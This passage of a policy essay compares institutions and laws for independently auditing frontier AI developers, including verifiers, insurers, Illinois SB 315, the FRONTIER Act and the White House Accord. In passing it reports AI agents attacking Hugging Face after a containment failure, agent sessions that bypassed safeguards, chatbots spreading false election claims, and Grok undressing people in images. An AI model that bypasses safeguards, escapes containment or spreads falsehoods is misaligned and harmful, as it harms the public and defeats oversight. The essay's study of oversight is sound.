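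A good retest therefore repeats the original test, to see whether anything changed, and adds new questions and a direct measure of the harm. It should also distinguish a fix from a change in the system's surroundings. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits begun only a few days apart can reach different results because the videos on the platform keep changing. Tests of chatbots that search the web have the same problem. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* describes a test in which Copilot and two Google tools repeated a false accusation against a candidate. After fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the same tools cited the fact-checkers. The answers improved, but perhaps only because the corrections were now on the web, and the tools might repeat the next false story just as readily. Running the old and new versions on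 the same day would show whether the tools themselves had improved, but usually only the developer still has the old version.

### What people already harmed are owed

Even a complete fix protects only future users. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019), submitted to Congress, describes drivers who lost income when Uber locked them out because software failed to match their selfies to their profile photographs. One driver sued for $227,033, alleging that the software did not recognize his dark skin and that he had no way to contest the decision. A transgender former driver reported being suspended after more than 100 identity checks in 18 months.

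At a minimum, someone in their position needs to learn that the system may have failed, and needs access to a person who can reverse the decision. If the system was at fault, they should also receive compensation for lost earnings. An audit can help with all of this, because it turns one person's suspicion into evidence of a pattern. The Dutch agency that pays student grants used an algorithm from 2012 to 2023 to decide which students to check for misuse. Outside audits showed that it discriminated, and *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that this led to recourse for the people affected. A public agency has a list of everyone it investigated, so those people are much easier to find than the users of a chatbot.

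A chatbot's developer may still have the conversations in its logs. If the developer learns in October that the chatbot has been giving a wrong registration deadline, it could find the users who asked and send them the right date while they can still register. The developer of the pharmacist's chatbot could warn people about the dose in the same way. Searching conversations raises privacy concerns, but the app could send corrections automatically, without any employee reading the conversations. This seems the least a developer should do when the error is serious and the affected users can still be reached.

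Compensation is harder to settle. A voter who missed a deadline would have to show that the chatbot's answer was the reason, and money can't restore the vote. People whom Grok undressed in images may never have used it, in which case xAI has no account through which to contact them, and restricting the feature doesn't delete copies that others have saved. They would probably need a court or a regulator to act for them. Quartz reports that the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X and that the European Commission ordered the company to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The order preserves evidence that victims may need later, but it doesn't compensate them.

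## Which institutions could do the checking

The people who retested products in these cases had different strengths. The nine Reuters journalists owed xAI nothing but couldn't see inside the company. The British government's testers had expert staff and early access to OpenAI's safeguards, but OpenAI could have sent them away. Five questions help to compare the institutions that might check frontier developers regularly:

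- Independence: does the institution gain or lose anything from a particular result?
- Access: can it see the models, records and staff it needs to see?
- Skill: can it run the right tests and interpret them?
- Power to compel: can it make a developer accept a check, or act on the result?
- Capacity: does it have the people and money to check every frontier developer, and to keep doing so?

### Private evaluators

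METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio have shown that small nonprofits can do skilled work on frontier models, but none of them can compel a developer to do anything. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the strongest of these groups as dependent on whatever access they can negotiate.

Staffing now limits METR more than funding does. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It still has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Six of them work inside Anthropic, and teams of that size at five developers would require 30 people, more than half its staff.

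Commercial firms may find it easier to grow. Vals AI, a startup that tests models on tasks from particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. A firm as large as Accenture could move many more people into this work. But these firms need paying clients, and so far the likely clients are the developers. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture's AI business, Faculty, directly because Anthropic considers the work urgent.

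### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has more technical staff than METR has employees. The government funds it, so developers cannot cut its income, but any developer can refuse to work with it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), by a legal scholar and a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to use the evaluation tools its AI institute builds.

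IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that a draft federal bill of June 2026 would have given the American institute, CAISI, $100 million a year to set standards and oversee private auditors. The bill would not have given any agency a veto over releases, but the US government can still stop a release when it wants to. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts that in the same month the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Such a restriction may prevent harm, but the public can't judge whether it was justified unless somebody tests the model and publishes the reasons.

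The EU AI Office has stronger formal powers than either institute. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can act through the office to demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer. The office also receives technical assistance from METR, so some of its expertise comes from an organization that developers can still refuse to work with.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which CAISI founded in November 2024, work out common testing methods, but the network does not carry out inspections. Common methods could eventually let one institute rely on another's results instead of repeating the tests.

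Public funding makes an institute independent of developers but not of politicians. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the network to advance practices that promote innovation and "reflect American values". CAISI's duties also include helping industry develop voluntary standards. A government that sees AI as a race with China may not welcome a finding that would delay its own companies' products.

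### How licensed verifiers would work

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government recognizes or licenses to check developers. The model grew out of a proposal that Hadfield and Clark first circulated in December 2019, under the name "regulatory markets". They wanted to solve two problems at once. Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and their rules go out of date quickly. Companies have the knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits. Hadfield and Clark would divide the work as follows:

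1. The government chooses an outcome. It can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI may approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private verifiers apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires each company to buy oversight from a licensed verifier. The company compares verifiers on cost and efficiency, and can switch.
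4. The verifier sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalizes violations. A verifier for banks might use its own AI tools to sample transactions automatically.
5. The government audits the verifiers against the outcome and can withdraw their licenses.

Competition gives verifiers a reason to invent better and cheaper tools, which Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build. A verifier could also hold licenses in several countries, so governments would not have to agree on a global standard before using the same tools.

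*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that passes a yearly audit is protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI would have remained liable for its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

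Ball defends this exchange by comparing AI with other technologies that nearly everything else depends on. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks holding a developer responsible for everything people do with AI would be just as unreasonable. He adds that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently, since only about half of the money awarded reaches them. The telephone comparison is weaker when a model gives a criminal expert advice, because a phone line contributes no expertise.

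When he wrote the proposal, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and has turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out a version in which the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard are separate. The testers would examine AI models with their own tools instead of only confirming that a developer does what it claims. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and voluntary for other harm to people and property.

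| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory for catastrophic risks, voluntary for other harms |
| Who sets the standard | The government sets outcomes | Verifiers publish standards; lawmakers could add targets later | The government sets outcomes |
| What the developer gains | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over misuse | In the voluntary part, a trusted seal, legal clarity and access to insurance |
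| What happens to a lax verifier | Loses its license | Loses its license, and all its clients lose their protection | Loses its license |

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would also divide the checking between two bodies. An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate, and a separate auditor would certify that the developer follows it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The IVO's review addresses the complaint that a company can comply fully with a weak framework. Some states have also begun to adopt parts of the IVO model, including California, which passed two laws on AI auditors in September.

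All versions have trouble measuring success when the harm is rare. A government can compare verifiers by counting fraudulent transactions. But suppose one verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. There is about a 95% chance that neither group will cause one within five years, in which case the two verifiers' records will look the same. Fathom (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a license when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". For catastrophic risks, the government might not have that evidence until a catastrophe has happened.

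A government could instead measure something easier, such as how often a model refuses test questions. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A verifier can check these figures quickly, but a model could meet them and still help someone who spread a dangerous request over several messages. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers partly by their methods and by how they handled near misses, which takes much more expertise than counting accidents.

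### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

In all three versions, at least some developers would choose their own verifier, which would want to be hired again. Clark and Hadfield warned in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that private regulators might help companies cheat on the government's goals. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that competition would make verifiers lax instead of accurate. He adds that legal protection makes this worse, because a developer that would otherwise reduce risk in any cost-effective way now has a reason to do only what earns the protection. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank where Weil is a fellow, republished the essay.

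Ball's answer is to make each developer's protection depend partly on its verifier's work for other clients. If companies A and B both pick the most lenient verifier and B's model causes a major harm, the government can revoke the verifier's license, and A then loses its protection too. This deters A only if the expected cost of losing the protection exceeds what A saves by using a lenient verifier. Suppose A saves $3 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $200 million. If the yearly chance of losing it is 1%, the expected cost is $2 million, and A still does better with the lenient verifier. At 5%, the expected cost is $10 million, and A should choose a stricter one.

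The government might also hesitate to use this power. Ball calls it a blunt instrument, suitable only for serious misconduct. If one verifier served most of the industry, revoking its license would expose many companies that had done nothing wrong, and they would lobby hard against it.

Weil thinks relying on revocation undermines the case for IVOs. To tell a good verifier from a lax one, a government needs technical experts and the independence to resist powerful companies. If it had both, it could probably check developers itself. But checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. A small government team could rerun some of a verifier's tests, much like the backchecks in Gujarat.

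How the government rewards verifiers also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a market in which private regulators compete for AI companies. It favors "vigilant" incentives, where governments reward regulators unless they miss unsafe behavior they should have detected. Paying regulators a bounty for each violation would work less well, because companies would adapt to how closely regulators were watching and regulators would have less reason to improve their methods.

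The government could also assign verifiers itself, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark expect competition for clients to produce better tools. Assigning verifiers would end that competition, but verifiers could still compete for good government ratings, and for clients in the voluntary part of Fathom's scheme.

### Insurers and the example of TÜV

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection organizations that now check cars, medical devices and many other products.

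The entrepreneurs combined inspection with insurance, so the association had to pay when it missed a dangerous boiler. Weil draws a similar lesson from Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they lost money when buildings burned.

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance for the harm they cause to others. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge any model. Insurers would hire specialists or contract with evaluators, then set a premium based on the developer's tests, training compute and release method. They could require fixes as a condition of cover. A large training run or a decision to release model weights would trigger a new assessment.

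An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a risk and loses clients if it overestimates one, so competition should reward accuracy. An IVO, by contrast, may lose a client by being accurate. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers sometimes have more reason to invest in safety than their customers do. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbors, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection. Similarly, an insurer with several AI developers as clients could gain from safety research that none of them would fund alone.

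The existing insurance market gives some grounds for doubt. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. However, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and its HSB division sells AI liability cover to small businesses, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. One example is water damage caused by a chatbot's installation guide, which is very different from the risks that frontier evaluators study.

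Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had loss records. They charge more when they have little evidence, which gives developers a reason to be easier to examine. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points to cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Cyber insurers set prices but did little to reduce the risk. CSIS says AI insurers face the same lack of information, because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Weil concedes that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification. A law that required insurance but not access to the developer might therefore lead to higher premiums and little checking.

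### Losses too large to insure

Insurance works worst for rare, enormous losses, which are a large part of the reason for checking frontier developers. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but if the policy pays no more than $5 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million. A safeguard that halved the probability would be worth $500 million a year to society but would justify cutting the premium by only $2.5 million.

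Suppose an ordinary accident would cost $100 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year. Halving that probability saves both society and the insurer $5 million a year. The insurer would therefore have twice as much incentive to prevent the ordinary accident, although the safeguard against the catastrophe is worth 100 times as much to society. Raising the limit helps only up to the amount that somebody can pay. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which is more than any private pool of capital could cover.

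The boiler owners had less of this problem, because the damage from an explosion was small enough for an association of businesses to insure.

Weil wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones, while public authorities watch the risks that premiums don't reflect. He doesn't claim that insurers would be good judges of catastrophic risk. He also argues that some precautions, such as better security for model weights and closer monitoring of agents, work against both ordinary and catastrophic harms. That is probably true of containment failures like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, but it is less clear for biological weapons, where a developer could have few ordinary claims and still have a dangerous model.

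Several proposals try to extend insurance towards larger losses:

- Every frontier developer could pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that companies would then have a reason to monitor each other and might form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, would have such an insurer enforce standards and review incidents. Dattani's plan comes closest to the first TÜV, though companies that own their inspector may all prefer it to be gentle.
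- The government could cover losses above a certain size, as it does for terrorism. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory insurance program in which developers pay a fee for each training run, priced according to its risk. The fee would discourage dangerous training even if the program could never pay for the worst outcome.
- Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. Weil favors this because the company still exists and can pay.

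All of these need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government make insurers estimate the cost of severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would at least show how much the insurers' estimates differ. If one insurer put the yearly probability at one in 100 and another at one in 100,000, the government would know not to rely on either insurer's premium.

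### Universities, civil society and the press

Academics, nonprofits and journalists usually depend less on developers than the other candidates do, because they can study released products without permission. But they can't examine a model that only employees use, and they can act on what they find only through publicity, complaints and sometimes lawsuits.

Outside groups such as newspapers and university researchers are numerous, but they have no plan for who checks what. Ten newspapers may test the same chatbot before an election while nobody tests its medical advice in Swahili. These groups also vary widely in skill, although they have produced some of the best retests, including Imana and colleagues' retest of Meta's housing ads.

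Civil society groups can also compare companies, as the Future of Life Institute does in its safety index. Forkast reports that the institute's graders gave the industry its lowest marks for controls against catastrophes. Grades like these can embarrass a company, but the graders can't inspect the controls directly.

### Who checks the checkers

Institutions can check an auditor before it starts work and after it has finished. In accreditation, which takes place beforehand, a recognized body examines whether the auditor has qualified staff, sound methods, good security and no disqualifying financial ties. Koivula and Tlaie want the field to agree on standards first and then have accreditation bodies apply them.

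The order matters because an accreditation body can't test whether auditors are competent until their task is defined. *Outsider Oversight* warns that certificates for companies' environmental and social conduct risk becoming "cheap talk" because it is unclear what the auditors are supposed to examine. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

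Even a qualified auditor can do poor work, so somebody also has to examine finished audits. In US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. It is a nonprofit that Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals. Brundage proposes a similar body for AI in *The Launch of AVERI*. It could attract experts by paying more than the government does, but it would answer to the public and have the power to impose fines or withdraw accreditation.

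Such a board could pick a few audits each year without warning, read the auditors' notes and rerun some of the tests. If an auditor reported finding no bypassed safeguards in 2,000 agent sessions, the board could reread 200 of them, chosen at random. If the auditor had missed bypasses in 2% of the sessions, the board would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one, and so could detect careless auditing without having to predict a catastrophe.

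*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also argues for standing bodies of this kind, and considers current approaches to auditing insufficient and potentially harmful. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a single body to provide evaluators with accreditation, funding and independence. Combining these tasks would be simpler for a young field, but an evaluator that fell out with the clearinghouse could lose its accreditation and income at once.

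An oversight board would also compete with auditors for staff. If the field has 300 specialists, a board that hired 30 would take a tenth of the people able to do the audits. The board would also need oversight itself. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's Government Accountability Office examine the market for verifiers every year, including its capacity and independence. The same commentary warns that a shortage of verifiers could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. The bill reduces that danger by requiring IVOs only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending.

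### Combinations

The table gives a rough judgment of each institution as of December 2026. The entries for IVOs and compulsory insurance describe proposals.

| Institution | Independence | Access | Skill | Power to compel | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators | Fairly high, but they need developers' goodwill | Sometimes deep, always negotiated | High | None | Small; METR has fewer than 50 employees |
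| Commercial evaluators | Low if the developer chooses and pays | Set by contract | Uneven | None | Can grow quickly |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Voluntary | High | None of their own | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in Britain |
| EU AI Office | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Backed by law | Partly from outside | Strong | Unclear |
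| Licensed IVOs | Low if developers choose them, higher if an agency does | Depends on the law | Unproven | Can refuse or withdraw certification | Still to be built |
| Insurers | Good for ordinary losses, weak for catastrophes | Can demand it as a condition of cover | Limited so far | Strong if insurance is compulsory | Much capital, little experience with frontier AI |
| Universities, civil society and the press | Usually high | Released products only | Varies widely | Publicity and lawsuits | Many people, patchy coverage |

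Governments and private evaluators have the most to offer each other. An agency with legal powers could choose an evaluator and require the developer to give it access, so the evaluator would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. The agency would get expertise that it can't easily hire. This arrangement suits catastrophic risks best. A compulsory levy on developers could cover the evaluator's fees.

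For ordinary harms, insurers could choose and pay the verifiers. This would reward verifiers for accuracy and give insurers the risk information they now lack when setting premiums. Researchers and journalists could check both arrangements by testing released products. If university researchers found a serious flaw in a chatbot a month after a verifier had approved it, the oversight board would know to examine that audit first.

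Some of the necessary tests don't exist yet, and none of these combinations would supply them. The Washington Examiner's article presents this gap as a reason to license private verifiers, because a market would attract the money and talent to develop the tests. It might, but verifiers could start selling certificates long before the tests are ready. Until then, a license should allow a verifier to certify only what it can measure.

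## Laws and agreements that require outside checks

Illinois is so far the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and its requirement doesn't start until 2028. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to outside evaluation of their most capable models. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationwide. Six companies have promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

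| | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers above the same training threshold, in two tiers by revenue and AI spending | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
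| What outsiders check | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | The model's systemic risks | Compliance with the framework; for the upper tier, also whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Whether internal controls work as intended |
| Who checks | An auditor the developer hires | Evaluators the developer appoints | An auditor the developer hires; for the upper tier, also a licensed verifier it hires | An auditor or evaluator the company hires |
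| Who sees the result | The public and the state, with redactions | The EU AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public sees a redacted audit; the Commerce Department also gets the verifier's report | A committee of the company's board |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day | None |

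### The Illinois audit

Under Illinois SB 315, an auditor checks whether a developer has published and followed a safety framework, reported on each new model, and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As in other compliance reviews, a developer with a lax framework can pass.

The law requires the auditor's report to describe the methods and the information reviewed, list the people involved and their conflicts of interest, explain any material departures from the rules, and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report personally, as Brundage and colleagues had recommended. Readers can therefore find out how the auditor reached a conclusion, unless the developer redacts that part.

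The rules on access are weaker. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the law does not mention interviews or access to models and computer systems. A cooperative developer would presumably allow both, but one that wanted to limit the audit could argue that "materials" does not cover interviews with its engineers. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

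Neither the auditor nor the client may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the law doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count. It also doesn't limit how many years a client can use the same auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect things like trade secrets and public safety, and must describe and justify them. National Law Review writes that the state receives the full report, but the statute gives the attorney general and the emergency management agency only the redacted one. Both would therefore have to rely on the developer's own description to judge whether a redaction was fair. Unlike METR's agreement with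 Anthropic, the Illinois law doesn't give auditors the right to publicly dispute a redaction.

The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the attorney general might still obtain it in a lawsuit. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. Failing to have the audit or to follow the framework is a violation, so a critical report could become evidence against the company.

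The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost at least that much, so a developer might pay no more for skipping its first audit than for having a good one. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The law also requires developers to retain an auditor annually but sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

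### States that have not yet required audits

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, contains no audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois duty as having "no analog in California or New York law". Otherwise the three states' laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026).

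California passed two more laws in September 2026 that prepare for audits but don't require developers to hire an auditor. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on these measures, describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The ban could keep out unqualified firms, but its effect on academics and journalists will depend on how broadly the state interprets "audit".

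Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to report back in November on whether to require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind the new laws, worries that companies may test their models mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

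Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study and recommend a law for licensing verifiers. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, if the commission completes this work as intended.

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI safety. California is organizing work on standards, though its auditors have no guaranteed clients. If California's working groups finish before 2028, Illinois auditors could adopt their standards, which would partly address TechNet's complaint that the Illinois audits would be too subjective.

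### The European code

The EU's code goes further than Illinois in one respect, because outsiders evaluate the model's risks and not only the company's compliance. Signatories agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They send the results to the EU AI Office as part of a longer report on the model.

A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

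The first exception spares developers a new outside evaluation for every small update, and the second keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release. But the developer makes the initial judgment that a model is "similarly safe", and evaluators are scarce. If the only three organizations that can test for a particular risk are busy, a developer could comply with the code without any outsider testing its model. The AI Office can limit this by asking for evidence that the developer searched for evaluators and by challenging weak comparisons between models.

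The code is voluntary. Signing it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, while a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this another way. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of turnover. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The risk of a large fine also gives signatories a reason to take the vague parts of the code seriously, because the Commission may interpret them more strictly than the company does.

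### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House on July 23, 2026. The bill would require an annual compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

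The audit provision closely follows the Illinois law, in places word for word, but would give auditors broader access. They would be entitled to timely access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials. An auditor could therefore insist on interviewing the engineers who run a monitor, or on comparing a platform's traffic with its logs, which would have exposed Anthropic's missing classifiers.

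Licensed verifiers would have a stronger position than auditors. At least every six months, they would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not change it before the government read it. They would have to state any material limits on their access. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with the possibility of renewal, and violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

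The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. The government would revoke a verifier's license if the models it had checked turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would still be tempted to please the developers who choose them, but staying silent about a suspected weakness would put their licenses at risk.

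The standard that verifiers would apply could let developers skip worthwhile safeguards. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model would easily meet the standard. A safeguard costing $10 million that halved the chance of catastrophe would save $500 million a year in expected losses, but the developer would not have to add it. A better test would be whether any further safeguard is worth its cost. The Commerce Department could perhaps move towards such a test when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments.

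The definition would also require verifiers to estimate benefits, which takes different skills from finding dangers. Developers will have much more material on the benefits, and an optimistic forecast of new medicines could justify almost any risk.

Another weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the bill's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Officials must consider improvements in efficiency when they review the threshold. But if better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, officials could not bring the model under the law.

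Verification would also take time to start. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year to comply after it first licensed a verifier able to take on a client. If no suitable organization applied for a license, the requirement would never take effect.

OpenAI supports the bill's independent assessments of whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The step is significant because this part of the bill requires more of OpenAI than a compliance audit would. But OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill, which also includes the emergency powers and the rules on state law.

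The main political dispute is over how the bill would affect state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's July summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. The full text of the revision had not appeared by the end of the month.

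Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting federal rules that the state has recognized as equivalent, but only if those rules include independent audits at least as strict in substance. Companies could then avoid two audits of the same controls, and Illinois would keep its audit requirement. A federal ban on such state requirements would make this arrangement unnecessary.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and any bill that hasn't passed before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Ted Lieu, a member of the incoming Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that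 states can exceed.

### The White House Accord

While Congress debates, the main national commitment in the United States is a single page. National Law Review describes the four layers of checks in the White House Accord:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into systems.
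2. An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that management acts on them.

The fourth layer is useful because a board can overrule a manager who wants to release a model on time. But the Accord does not specify what makes an auditor independent or qualified, how the auditor should test the controls, whether anyone outside the company will see the results, or what the committee must do about a serious finding. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no agency supervises it.

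The signatories set dates at a meeting with administration officials on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

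This sequence leaves the auditor with little to examine at first. A company can hire an auditor a month before the standards exist, and its board may review compliance before the auditor has had time to report. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit takes a few weeks to a few months, and the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The January meeting can therefore show that the company has set up a committee, but probably not that its controls work.

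The signatories will at least develop common standards, and the Accord suggests that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Developers would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring what they say they already do. But companies that write the standards for their own audits may choose ones they already meet. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the Accord.

### Government testing and the international statement

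The US government also tests some models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but after the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that month, developers might reasonably doubt that they are free to refuse access.

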